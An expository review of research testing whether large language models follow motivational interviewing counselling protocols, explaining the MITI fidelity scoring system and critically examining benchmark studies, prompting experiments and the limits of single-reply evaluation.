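# Large language models as mental-health counsellors: can they follow evidence-based counselling protocols?

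## Motivational interviewing and how fidelity to it is scored

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method for people who are ambivalent about changing a behaviour, such as drinking, smoking or skipping medication. The counsellor asks questions and listens in a way that draws out the client's own reasons for changing, rather than arguing for the change. The psychologist William Miller published the first description of the method in 1983. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller (2023) traces its spread through many professions, countries and languages.

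MI has also become the usual test case for a newer question, whether a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can follow an evidence-based counselling protocol. A protocol is a written account of what a counsellor should do in a session, and it is evidence-based if researchers have tested the method against alternatives in controlled trials. Many people already take their troubles to general-purpose chatbots that were not trained specially for counselling, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, call proper evaluation urgent for that reason. MI suits this kind of test because it has a published scoring manual, which a trained person can use to give a recorded session several scores for fidelity, meaning how closely the session kept to the protocol.

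### How the method works

A smoker who is unsure about quitting will usually say things both for and against it. "I need to quit smoking" is change talk, speech in favour of changing. "It's the only break I get all day" is sustain talk, speech in favour of staying the same. Many people who want to help respond to sustain talk by correcting it, a habit that MI trainers call the righting reflex. In MI this is a mistake, because people tend to defend whichever side someone else attacks, and the smoker ends up arguing for smoking.

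An MI conversation has four tasks. In engaging, the counsellor builds a working relationship with the client, and in focusing, they agree on which behaviour to discuss. In evoking, which sets MI apart from ordinary supportive listening, the counsellor brings out the client's mixed feelings and then gives increasing attention to the change talk among them. Planning turns the resulting motivation into concrete steps. The order matters because a counsellor who asks for a plan in the first few minutes has not yet helped the client develop the motivation to make it their own. Zhu and colleagues worked with MI experts to divide evoking into stages: the client first voices both sides, then produces more change talk and less sustain talk, and only then discusses next steps.

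In motivational interviewing, the counsellor asks open questions, affirms the client's strengths and efforts, asks permission before offering advice, and says outright that the decision belongs to the client. Above all, the counsellor reflects, which means responding with a statement that gives back something the client has just said. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) illustrate this in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* with a client complaining about the household's third speeding ticket in three months. "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection, because it adds little to what the client said. "This is the last straw for you" is a complex reflection, because it supplies a meaning the client had not put into words and so invites the client to go further.

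### Does it work, and does fidelity matter?

With human counsellors, MI has modest effects. *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (Cochrane, 2023) reviewed 93 randomised trials with 22,776 people. Compared with no treatment, MI reduced substance use by about half a standard deviation straight after the sessions and a fifth at short-term follow-up, but it made little or no difference compared with usual treatment or another active treatment. The reviewers had at best moderate confidence in these results and urged counsellors to report fidelity, so that reviewers can tell whether the treatment in a trial was really MI.

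*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) gives the standard argument for why fidelity matters. It proposes that training changes what counsellors do, which changes what clients say, which in turn predicts what clients later do. It names two active ingredients, a relational one (empathy and a cooperative spirit) and a technical one (drawing out change talk and reinforcing it). If this is right, a score for the counsellor's behaviour also gives some indication of how the client will do.

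*The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 studies that tested these links by coding recorded sessions and following up the clients. The studies covered 1,004 people, most of them adult drinkers. The results are correlations, where 0 means no relation, 1 means a perfect one, and a minus sign means one quantity falls as the other rises. Counsellors who used more MI skills had clients who voiced more change talk (.26), though not less sustain talk. Change talk alone did not predict how clients fared afterwards (.06, not distinguishable from zero). More sustain talk predicted worse outcomes (−.24), and more change talk relative to sustain talk predicted better ones (.12). Confronting clients, warning them or giving unrequested advice went with less change talk (−.17) and slightly more sustain talk (.07). Five of the seven links tested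 matched the theory's predictions, though the links were small.

Even the .26 is probably too high. Some of the pooled studies compared totals for whole sessions and found a correlation of .52, but a long, talkative session will contain more of everything. Others looked at what the client said directly after each counsellor action, which is closer to what the theory claims, and found a correlation of .09.

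Four years later, a larger analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018), dealt with the problem by using proportions instead of totals. It pooled 36 studies with 3,025 people. When a larger share of the counsellor's behaviour fitted MI, change talk made up a larger share of what the client said (r = .11), and clients with a larger share of change talk later cut down the risky behaviour more (r = .16). A correlation of .11 accounts for about 1% of the variation. The proportion of complex reflections had an even weaker link to change talk (.05), the ratio of reflections to questions had no detectable link to it (.03), and coders' ratings of empathy did not predict outcomes. Empathy may have failed to predict outcomes partly because the counsellors, who were mostly following a manual in research settings, averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy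 and so differed little from one another. *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (Romano and Peters, 2014), which reviewed 37 studies without pooling them, reached a more favourable conclusion, that clients' language in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes.

So a high fidelity score is weak evidence that a client will do better. It is even weaker when the counsellor is a language model, because all these correlations come from human counsellors.

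### The two coding systems

Miller and colleagues at the University of New Mexico developed the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) in 1997 to judge taped sessions, and *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) set out a later version. A MISC coder classifies the client's speech as well as the counsellor's, so researchers can see whether change talk increased. The MISC has more than 30 variables, which makes it slow and expensive to use, according to *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills*. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, changed the scale for rating whole sessions from seven points to five, so scores from different versions need converting before they are compared.

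The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is a brief coding system in which a coder listens once to 20 minutes of a session and scores only the counsellor. CASAA, the university addiction research centre that distributes the MITI, acknowledges in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* that such a brief system has to leave out the client's change talk. A MITI score therefore describes what the counsellor tried to do, not whether the client moved towards change. Moyers and colleagues even tell coders not to mark a counsellor down when a client doesn't respond to good attempts to draw out change talk. The MITI is nonetheless the most widely used standard in research and training, according to *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of MI in veterinary practice, and some recent tests of language models use version 4.2.1.

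Before scoring starts, someone has to tell the coder which behaviour the session aims to change. Cutting down drinking qualifies, but "becoming a better person" is too vague for two coders to agree on which remarks count as change talk. Moyers and colleagues also warn against relying on the MITI when the counsellor does not want to steer the client towards a particular goal. The MITI is therefore unsuited to much of what people bring to a chatbot, such as grief or a hard choice between two jobs.

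### The four global scores

The coder first gives the whole segment four ratings from 1 to 5. Each rating starts at 3 and moves up or down, and prominent examples of poor practice normally rule out a 5.

| Global score | A counsellor who earns 1 | A counsellor who earns 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | pays no attention to the client's language in favour of change | works consistently to deepen and strengthen that language |
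| Softening sustain talk | keeps responding in ways that bring out more arguments for the status quo | works consistently to take the strength and momentum out of those arguments |
| Partnership | acts as the expert for most of the session | shares control, so that the client's contributions substantially shape the session |
| Empathy | gives little or no attention to the client's point of view | grasps what the client means but has not yet said |

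If a client never voices any sustain talk, the coder cannot know whether the counsellor skilfully avoided provoking it or the client had none. When rating how well the counsellor softens sustain talk, Moyers and colleagues give the counsellor the benefit of the doubt and accept that this will now and then produce "dubiously high ratings". This matters for tests with simulated clients, because a counsellor who faces an easy client can score well on this measure without having done anything difficult.

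Partnership and softening sustain talk can also conflict. A counsellor may need to spend time on a client's reasons for not changing to win trust, and a coder who heard only that part would score the counsellor low on softening sustain talk. Moyers and colleagues accept this trade-off and ask coders to judge the session's overall pattern.

Empathy needs the most care because the word has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The coder rates the counsellor's effort to grasp the client's perspective and to show that understanding. Sympathy, warmth, support and taking the client's side do not count. A plain sentence that captures what the client meant should therefore score higher than a reply full of kind phrases that misses the point. When a study instead asks clients how empathic the counsellor was, they report whether they felt understood, and kind phrases may well contribute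 to that feeling. Both measures are legitimate, but they assess different things, and a high score on one is not evidence of a high score on the other.

### The behaviour counts

The coder also counts ten counsellor behaviours: giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, questions, simple reflections, complex reflections, affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy, and confronting. The unit is the volley, which is everything the counsellor says before the client speaks again. In a text chat, a volley is one message.

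Within a volley, each code counts at most once. "You are worried about your drinking; has this been a problem before?" earns one reflection and one question. A message with three reflections and four questions also earns one reflection and one question, and if any of the reflections is complex, the coder records a complex one. Length therefore buys a counsellor less than one might expect. The rule also has a consequence for counsellors, human or otherwise, who end every message with a question: they cannot get above one reflection per question, however much they reflect. To reach two per question, at least half of the messages that contain a reflection must contain no question. (Invitations to share control, such as "How can I help you with this?", go down as seeking collaboration and escape the tally of questions.)

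When in doubt, the coder mostly chooses the reading less favourable to the counsellor. The coder scores a reflection that could be simple or complex as simple, and does not count a remark as an affirmation if it might be something else. "You did great!" does not count either, because an affirmation has to name something specific about the client. The coder usually stops counting an affirmation after two or three repetitions. The one exception concerns advice. If the coder cannot decide whether the counsellor is giving information or persuading, the coder records it as giving information.

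Only two of the ten behaviours, confronting and persuading without permission, count as MI-non-adherent. "Continuing to drink at these levels can really harm your liver" is persuasion. If the client has asked for the counsellor's opinion, the same warning becomes persuading with permission, which counts neither for nor against the counsellor. People often ask chatbots what they should do, so a model can give a great deal of advice without any of it counting as non-adherent. Coders can correct for this by lowering the partnership score if the permission looks perfunctory or if the counsellor uses it to give far more information than the client agreed to hear.

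### Summary measures and thresholds

The coder calculates six summary measures from the ratings and tallies. Moyers and colleagues give two thresholds for each of four of these measures, "fair" for basic competence and "good" for proficiency.

| Measure | Formula | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical score | (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) ÷ 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | (partnership + empathy) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
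| Complex reflections | complex ÷ (simple + complex) | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | (simple + complex) ÷ questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| MI-adherent behaviours | affirming + seeking collaboration + emphasising autonomy | none set | none set |
| MI-non-adherent behaviours | confronting + persuading without permission | none set | none set |

The threshold for "fair" is higher on the relational score than on the technical one because MI theory treats the relationship as the foundation for everything else. Moyers and colleagues say the thresholds rest on expert opinion, without norms or validity data, and that coders should use them alongside other information. In the manual's appendix, they are a little more confident about the thresholds for complex reflections and the reflection-to-question ratio, which they kept from earlier versions because they thought there was enough evidence.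 The 2018 pooled correlations of .05 and .03 do not give that confidence much support.

A session might contain 10 questions, 8 simple reflections and 4 complex ones, and the coder might give it 4 for cultivating change talk, 3 for softening sustain talk, 4 for partnership and 4 for empathy. The ratio of reflections to questions is 12 to 10, or 1.2, which is fair. The share of complex reflections, which measures depth, is 4 out of 12, or 33%, which is below the threshold for fair. The technical score is (4 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3.5, which is fair, and the relational score is (4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4, which is good. The manual has no rule for combining these into a single verdict, so an accurate description has to give all four results. If the coder had classed one of the simple reflections as complex, the share would have been 5 out of 12, or 42%, and the session would have been at least fair on every measure.

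Papers do not always quote the manual's thresholds accurately. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) lists them correctly in its methods, but its abstract describes fair competence as global scores above 3.5 and good competence as scores above 4. By that description, this session's technical score of 3.5 would fail, and its relational score of 4 would drop from good to fair. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio of MI-adherent behaviours to adherent and non-adherent behaviours combined. This is a sensible way to account for raw totals growing with the length of a conversation, but Moyers and colleagues had dropped the ratio from the manual as misleading and uninformative, particularly for sessions with no behaviours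 of either kind.

The quality of the scores also depends on who does the coding. Coders using an earlier version of the MITI generally needed more than 40 hours of training to agree well, according to *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*. In *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a randomised trial with clinicians who treat US veterans and soldiers, outside consultants did the coding without knowing which training each clinician had received. Coders in studies of language models have had less training. Hu and colleagues' two coders were graduate students who read the manual, attended two online sessions with a certified trainer and practised on four sample dialogues. Jha and colleagues' coders, an addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, taught themselves from the manual and 20 example transcripts,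 then compared notes over three practice rounds. They agreed well on most codes but less well on rare ones such as seeking collaboration.

### Three ways to test a model

Researchers have used three designs to obtain sessions for scoring, and the choice of design limits what a score can mean.

The frozen-transcript test uses an existing session between a counsellor and a client. At each counsellor turn, the model reads the conversation so far and writes the next line. The researchers record that line, then continue with the original counsellor's line, so in Jha and colleagues' version the model never sees anything it wrote earlier. Researchers can use this design to compare how well different models and a human counsellor respond at the same points in a session. They cannot use it to test whether a model can lead a conversation, because the client is always replying to the original counsellor.

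In a simulated-client test, the model holds a whole conversation with a stand-in for the client, who may be another language model, as in Zhu and colleagues' work, or a person playing a part. In Hu and colleagues' study, two researchers played the clients, working from profiles that fixed each client's problem, the reasons behind it and the client's readiness to change. Such a test can show whether a model keeps to MI over many turns and copes with the results of its own replies, but not how people who have the problem would react, and its findings depend on how realistic the imitation is.

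In live sessions, the model counsels real people who smoke, drink or want help. These sessions are slow and expensive, and Zhu and colleagues note that exposing participants to an unqualified counsellor is ethically difficult. Researchers can see what people say to a model and whether they come back or change, but they cannot test every model on the same client. Without a comparison group, they also cannot separate the model's effect from changes some people would have made anyway.

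## The view that general-purpose models already meet the standard

Some researchers who have scored ordinary chat models on MI conclude that the models already perform at or near the level of trained counsellors. They think a careful prompt (the written instructions given to a model) is enough, and that nobody needs to train a special counselling model. Jha and colleagues, who work in an addiction unit at India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences in Bengaluru, make the fullest case, arguing that the best general-purpose models match trained therapists on the MITI and in some respects beat them. Once clinical studies support it, they want health services that are short of counsellors to consider using such models, including open ones that a clinic can download and run itself.

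### The shortage of skilled counsellors

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worldwide burden of anxiety and depression has roughly doubled since the 1990s, and that the number of clinicians has not kept up. Motivational interviewing (MI) has proved hard to teach, so training more counsellors may not close the gap. Hall, Staiger and colleagues (2015) reviewed 20 studies of MI training in *After 30 years of dissemination, have we achieved sustained practice change*. They judged it unlikely that three-quarters of clinicians would reach beginning proficiency, the lower of the two thresholds in older versions of the MITI, without continued training and measurement of their skill. Only 12 studies had enough data to check against that threshold, and two reached it, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *How Effective are Motivational Interview (MI) Trainings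 for Addiction?*. In both, supervisors kept monitoring the clinicians' work long after the first course.

Even experienced counsellors can be slow to learn motivational interviewing (MI). *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* followed three counsellors at Sweden's national tobacco quitline, each with eight to ten years on the line, for two and a half years. They had a 12-hour workshop and then 84 hours of group supervision, with feedback on coded recordings of their own calls. At the first assessment, all three were below beginning proficiency on every measure that had a threshold. Their average empathy score took about a year to reach the threshold, and their average for "MI spirit", which combined ratings for evocation, collaboration and support for autonomy, took almost two. Each counsellor's scores also rose and fell considerably between assessments.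 These three may have been better than most, since the other six counsellors in the MI group were left out, four of them for having too few recordings.

Nurses have had similar trouble with motivational interviewing. In a Dutch randomised trial, trained nurses showed minimal improvement in their skills compared with untrained nurses a year after the training (Jansink, Braspenning and colleagues, 2013, *Minimal improvement of nurses' motivational interviewing skills in routine diabetes care*). *Proficiency in Motivational Interviewing among Nurses in Child Health Services* (Enö Persson, Bohman and colleagues, 2016) notes that skills tend to erode after a workshop if no coaching follows.

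This lowers the standard a model must meet to match the existing service, but it isn't evidence that a model counsels well. The argument is strongest where people would otherwise get no treatment, because the Cochrane review found that MI is clearly better than no treatment but hardly different from other treatment. The argument also assumes that MI from a model works as it does from a person, which a fidelity score cannot establish.

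Until recently, researchers had seldom checked even whether AI systems followed MI faithfully. Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, found 15 studies of AI systems that delivered MI, six of which had formally assessed fidelity. In one of these, 88% of the reflections an AI system wrote met the researchers' MI criteria. But a counsellor can write good reflections and still run a poor session, so Jha and colleagues set out to apply the whole MITI, as they would to a human counsellor.

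### The Bengaluru benchmark

The ten models came from LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chat models by users' votes, as it stood at the end of May 2025. Three were proprietary (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) and seven were open, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, a Mistral model and several models related to Llama. All ten were therefore at least 18 months old by December 2026.

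The benchmark used two sets of transcripts to compare the models with an expert at her best and with an expert on an ordinary day. For the first set, the team wrote 100 sessions about alcohol or tobacco, 55 from training videos and 45 from memories of real clients. Three addiction psychiatrists reviewed the sessions and threw out four. Jha, also an addiction psychiatrist, then rewrote the counsellor's lines in the remaining 96 to be as faithful to MI as she could make them, with no time limit. For the second set, the team recorded 34 real MI sessions that a psychiatrist held with 30 patients at the clinic, mostly about alcohol or opioids. They transcribed the recordings and translated the ten in Hindi.

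All ten models then took the frozen-transcript test on the written sessions, and the three that ranked best (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3) took it on the real ones. Each model received a description of the case and began replying after the first two exchanges.

In the written sessions, every model reached "good" on the technical score, the relational score and the share of complex reflections. But only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 had a median reflection-to-question ratio above 2, the threshold for "good". Two open models scored below "fair" on at least one measure, although the abstract describes all ten as fair to good. No model confronted the client or persuaded without permission. But the psychiatrist scored highest on MI-adherent behaviours, such as affirming, followed by Grok 3. Jha and colleagues consider this the models' most important shortfall because they regard these behaviours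 as the spirit of MI and the ones most closely tied to change talk.

On the real sessions all three models reached "good" on all four measures, and two of the gaps with the psychiatrist were very large.

| Real sessions | Psychiatrist | Three best models | Threshold for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 39% | 96–99% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.2 | 2.8–8.7 | 2 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27–46 | none |

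The psychiatrist's 39% is just under the 40% needed for "fair", which fits the argument that working clinicians often miss the standard. The transcripts show how the gap with the models arises. One patient, whose father used to drink from early morning, says he was more interested in sport and kept off alcohol and cigarettes until he had graduated. The psychiatrist replies "Okay." Gemini 2.5 Pro describes this as a conscious choice to go a different way from his father. Gemini's reply is coded as a complex reflection, while "Okay" earns no code. Jha and colleagues concede that the models' lead may therefore be partly a measurement artefact, since a brief acknowledgement can be the more natural and helpful response.

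### The composite ranking

The MITI has no overall score, so Jha and colleagues ranked the psychiatrist and the models on each transcript by five measures: technical score, relational score, share of complex reflections, reflection-to-question ratio, and brevity, measured by median words per reply. They then averaged the five ranks for the psychiatrist and for each model, and ranked the averages.

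On the written sessions, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the strongest models and sometimes beat the psychiatrist's polished lines. Gemma 3 was the strongest open model. On the real sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts and the psychiatrist on 7.

The brevity measure was meant to stop models from winning by writing more, but it carries only a fifth of the weight. With four contestants, a model that comes first on all four MITI measures and last on brevity has an average rank of 1.6, while a psychiatrist with the opposite results averages 3.4. Ranks also discard the size of a difference, so a ratio of 2.1 against 2.0 counts the same as 8.7 against 1.2. The ranking leaves out MI-adherent behaviours, on which the psychiatrist beat every model in the written sessions, and including them might have made the contest closer. The 26 wins fairly summarise how the models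 did on the four measures that have thresholds, but they are a poorer guide to which counsellor was better overall.

### Who coded the transcripts

The two coders, Jha and a clinical psychologist, scored the same 100 transcripts to measure how well they agreed. The intraclass correlation is 1 when coders agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. It was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the four global scores and 0.94 for complex reflections, but only 0.55 for giving information and 0.42 for seeking collaboration.

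Fifteen of those 100 transcripts were deliberately bad. The team had told Gemini 2.5 Pro to play an impatient, lecturing counsellor so that the coders would have some confrontation to find. Including these transcripts was sensible, but it tends to raise the agreement figures, because coders can tell a lecture from MI more easily than they can tell fair MI from good MI. The other 85 came from the written sessions. The exercise included no real sessions, so the agreement figures do not cover the part of the benchmark where the models won by the widest margin.

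That leaves more than a thousand transcripts. Jha and colleagues name the same two people as the study's coders, but do not say how the two divided these transcripts or whether both scored each one. Jha's part in the coding matters because she had written the psychiatrist's lines in the 96 written sessions. The team hid the counsellor's identity from the coders, but people tend to recognise their own sentences, and a reply of 7 words next to one of 45 gives a strong hint about which is the model's. There is no sign that this biased the scores, and any bias on the written sessions would probably favour the psychiatrist. Still, the result would have been much more convincing if the coders had played no part in writing the transcripts.

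### Could psychiatrists tell the difference?

The team also asked two other addiction psychiatrists to guess whether each counsellor was human or AI. The psychiatrists read 288 transcripts, made up of the 96 written sessions in three versions, with the counsellor's lines by Jha, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemma 3. They knew that two-thirds of the counsellors were models.

The psychiatrists were right 56% of the time, slightly better than guessing. They answered "AI" for 56% of the transcripts, and someone who gave that answer at random just as often would have been right about 52% of the time. Answering "AI" every time would have been right 67% of the time, but that comparison makes the psychiatrists look worse than they were, because they did not answer that way.

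D-prime allows for this. It takes the rates at which the psychiatrists correctly labelled a model as AI and wrongly labelled the human as AI, converts both to positions on a bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A score of 0 means no ability to tell the model from the human. The psychiatrists labelled 57% of Gemini's transcripts, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of the human ones as AI, which gives a d-prime of 0.17 for Gemini and 0.25 for Gemma, both very low. The two psychiatrists also hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so they probably didn't share a reliable clue.

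The difference between the models and the human was not statistically significant, though for Gemma it came close (p = 0.06), and a larger panel might have found a significant difference. A more important limit is that the human lines were ones Jha had written, so the test compared prompted models with a psychiatrist's most careful writing. In the live sessions, the psychiatrist's typical reply was at most a quarter as long as Gemini's, so the panel could probably have identified the models by length alone. Jha and colleagues treat the result as a proxy for how natural the conversation sounds, which seems reasonable for written dialogue.

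### What prompting changes

Holders of this view stress the importance of the prompt. Jha and colleagues tried increasingly detailed prompts before settling on one several pages long. It defines change talk and sustain talk, explains the partnership and acceptance expected of a counsellor in motivational interviewing, describes the four tasks and the main skills, and lists signs that a session is going well. It then instructs the model to identify which task the session has reached, draft a line, consider how that line would help, and output only the line.

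Two of the prompt's instructions bear directly on the scores. The first is to avoid ending every reply with a question because this can seem mechanical, and the habit also lowers the reflection-to-question ratio. The second is to make reflections add something to the discussion, which is close to the MITI's definition of a complex reflection. The models were therefore partly following instructions to do what the scores measure. Human trainees get the same help, however, which weakens this objection. The models reached the threshold with a prompt of about three pages, while the average for counsellors at the Swedish quitline took over a year to reach it, even though supervisors spent months pushing them towards more complex reflections.

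The benchmark cannot show how much of the result came from the prompt, because no model was tested without it. Jha and colleagues suggest that a simpler prompt may be one reason why GPT-4o scored lower in an earlier study, but that study also differed in having the model hold whole conversations with actors.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, testing GPT-4, a model from 2023, with and without a tailored prompt. They trained a classifier on 133 transcripts of motivational interviewing demonstration videos, each labelled as high or low quality, to predict the label from the counsellor's techniques and word choices. The classifier's strongest sign of low quality was unrequested advice, and its strongest sign of high quality was complex reflections. The researchers used these results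 to write a chain-of-thought prompt, which gives advice on each feature and has the model reason step by step before it answers.

The classifier rated 38% of plain GPT-4's responses as high quality, compared with 47% of the prompted model's and 53% of the human therapists'. Prompting closed more than half of the gap, but the remaining difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), so "therapist-level" in the title overstates the finding. The abstract gives an odds ratio of 1.21 for the difference between GPT-4 and the therapists, but in the results that figure is for the improvement from prompting.

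The prompt changed some habits more readily than others. GPT-4 gave less unrequested advice, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and ended up well below the human therapists on this. Simple reflections rose slightly and complex ones fell slightly. Words in the "need" category became more common, although the prompt had said to avoid them. (Some of these may have been harmless, since "you need a break from all this" can be a good reflection.)

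These percentages need a good deal of caution. Huang and colleagues call their measure "user-perceived quality", but no client or MITI coder rated GPT-4's replies. The classifier also relied on features such as commas and apostrophes, and part of the improvement may come from the sharp fall in apostrophes after the prompt discouraged them. GPT-4's scores could also be too low. The original videos were mostly of high quality, so the team used GPT-4 to write extra dialogues to balance the set, which grew from 133 to 598. If GPT-4 wrote many of the poor examples, the classifier may have learned to treat GPT-4's style as a sign of poor counselling.

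Newer models do not always respond to instructions of this kind. Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, tested three 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and similar treatments. CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, so this was not a test of MI. With a prompt that clinicians had helped to write, the models asked questions far more often than the human therapists did at the same points. Adding a list of ten kinds of therapeutic move to the prompt changed little. The researchers then made each move a tool that the model could call before replying, so that it chose a move first and then wrote a line to fit. This roughly halved the average gap between models and therapists, and the models asked fewer questions. Baldo and colleagues caution that resembling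 a therapist's mix of moves does not make a model a competent therapist. But their result suggests that the wording of a prompt is not the only thing that matters, and that excessive questioning, which also showed up in the Bengaluru ratios, has persisted in later models.

*MIThinker* (2026) describes a specially trained add-on that helps a model plan its replies, and reports scores close to those of human counsellors in good demonstration sessions. This supports the claim that software can score well on motivational interviewing, but it doesn't show that an ordinary chat model can do so with instructions alone.

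### Other tests, and newer models

Rodrigues, Azenha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude, Gemini and Llama 2 on one script in which a person is ambivalent about drinking less. The study, *Testing Empathy in Machines*, is a conference abstract from a psychiatry department in Lisbon. GPT-4 kept to motivational interviewing (MI) most consistently, with accurate reflections and no confrontation. Claude was close behind but less reliable when the client resisted. Gemini asked clear open questions but then slipped into recommendations. GPT-3.5 often gave advice, and Llama 2 mostly gave advice and did little to draw out change talk.

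The order suggests that MI skill has improved with general ability, as this view would predict. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single script with no numerical scores, and the abstract does not specify which versions of Claude and Gemini were used. Gemini tended to be directive in Lisbon but not in Bengaluru, which could be due to a different version, a different prompt or both. Rodrigues and colleagues do not hold this view. They concluded that the models reproduce surface features of MI but cannot yet maintain a consistent therapeutic stance.

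A larger frozen-transcript test gives the view modest support. In *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, write 3,706 counsellor turns from 154 high-fidelity MI sessions. An automated rater gave the replies an average of 0.72 out of 1 for how well they fitted the conversation. Their similarity to the counsellor's actual replies, in wording and meaning, was only 0.29, where 1 is identical. Good replies can differ from each other, so the low similarity is not strong evidence against the model. The score for fit is hard to interpret because the study had no human coders and no comparison, such as the score an out-of-place reply would get. Where the model's replies differed most from the counsellors', the counsellors were often clarifying something or closing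 the session, while the model kept reflecting and empathising.

Research on MI has lagged behind the models people now use. The newest model in a published MI test appears to be GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Zhu and colleagues had it play both counsellor and client, with no human counsellor for comparison. No published MI test seems to compare a model released in 2026 with human counsellors. Such models can reasonably be expected to do at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Bengaluru test, but this is a guess until someone runs it.

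### The limits its holders accept

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they judged single replies in context, not whole conversations conducted by a model. Other researchers consider this a serious limitation. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), which scored single replies from small open models to resistant clients, notes that MI fidelity should be judged over a whole session, and that a reply that looks like giving in may be a deliberate concession. Conversely, a reflection that earns full marks may be the wrong move in its session, for example if it is the fifth in a row and the client is ready to make a plan.

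There were only 34 real sessions, all from one clinic. Of the 30 patients, 29 were men, and all had come for help with substance use. People who have already sought help are likely to be easier to counsel than those sent by a partner or doctor. The models received only text, some of it translated, while the psychiatrist could hear and see the patient but had to answer within seconds. The models did not have to handle silences, and the psychiatrist may have accompanied a short "yeah" with a nod that the transcript doesn't record.

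For these reasons, Jha and colleagues do not yet recommend using a model with patients. They want researchers to first test models in full conversations with simulated clients who respond to the model's replies, and then run trials with real patients. They also say that any automated motivational interviewing would need strict oversight.

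## The view that models produce the techniques without conducting the session

Jha and colleagues tested whether a model can write the next line of someone else's session. They did not test whether it can run a session itself, which other researchers think matters more than anything the Bengaluru benchmark measured. These researchers accept that general-purpose models write good reflections and open questions, but expect a model in charge of a whole conversation to use them at the wrong moments, say too much and lose direction.

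*CALM-IT* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how the models work. A language model generates whatever reply best fits the conversation so far. Nothing in that process makes it track the client's progress or the session's purpose, so small misjudgements can build up. If this is right, a model should do worse when leading a conversation than when filling in lines for someone else, and worse late in a session than early on.

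### Good replies and well-run sessions

Suppose a smoker says, "My daughter has started coughing at night." Five minutes into a session, "You're worried that your smoking is behind it" is a good complex reflection. Half an hour later, it may be a poor reply if the smoker has already made that point three times and has just asked how other people manage to quit, because by then the counsellor should be helping with a plan.

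The tallies in the MITI do not measure this difference. Shuffling a counsellor's replies into random order would not change the share of complex reflections or the reflection-to-question ratio. The four global scores should fall, because the coder bases them on how the whole segment went, so they are more useful for judging this view.

### Praise at the wrong moment

Başar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Reflect?*, asked people to judge reflections one at a time. They took 160 short excerpts from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcribed counselling conversations. Each excerpt ended where the human counsellor had reflected, and GPT-4, Llama 2 and BLOOM, an openly developed model, each wrote a reflection for the same point under four prompts. The team recruited 184 members of the public online to score the reflections from −3 to 3 for appropriateness, specificity,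 naturalness and engagement.

Under every prompt, GPT-4's reflections scored higher than the human counsellors' on all four criteria. Llama 2's mostly did too, and BLOOM's scored about the same as the humans'. But when the same raters compared the models' reflections directly with the human one, only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt ranked above the human counsellors (GPT-4 with five turns of context and brief instructions). One tied with them and ten ranked below.

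Başar and colleagues give two examples that explain why some researchers distrust high ratings for single replies. In the first, a client admits to drinking a little more since a divorce but doesn't think it is much of a problem. The counsellor answers, "It doesn't feel like a problem to you right now." Three raters gave this an average of −2.6 for appropriateness. GPT-4's reply, which got the maximum score of 3, was about 60 words long. It told the client that acknowledging the effect of these life changes was an essential first step, though the client had hardly taken it, and went on to explain how to think about alcohol. The counsellor's reply is arguably better by the standards of motivational interviewing, since it shows the client that the counsellor has understood and gives the client nothing to argue with.

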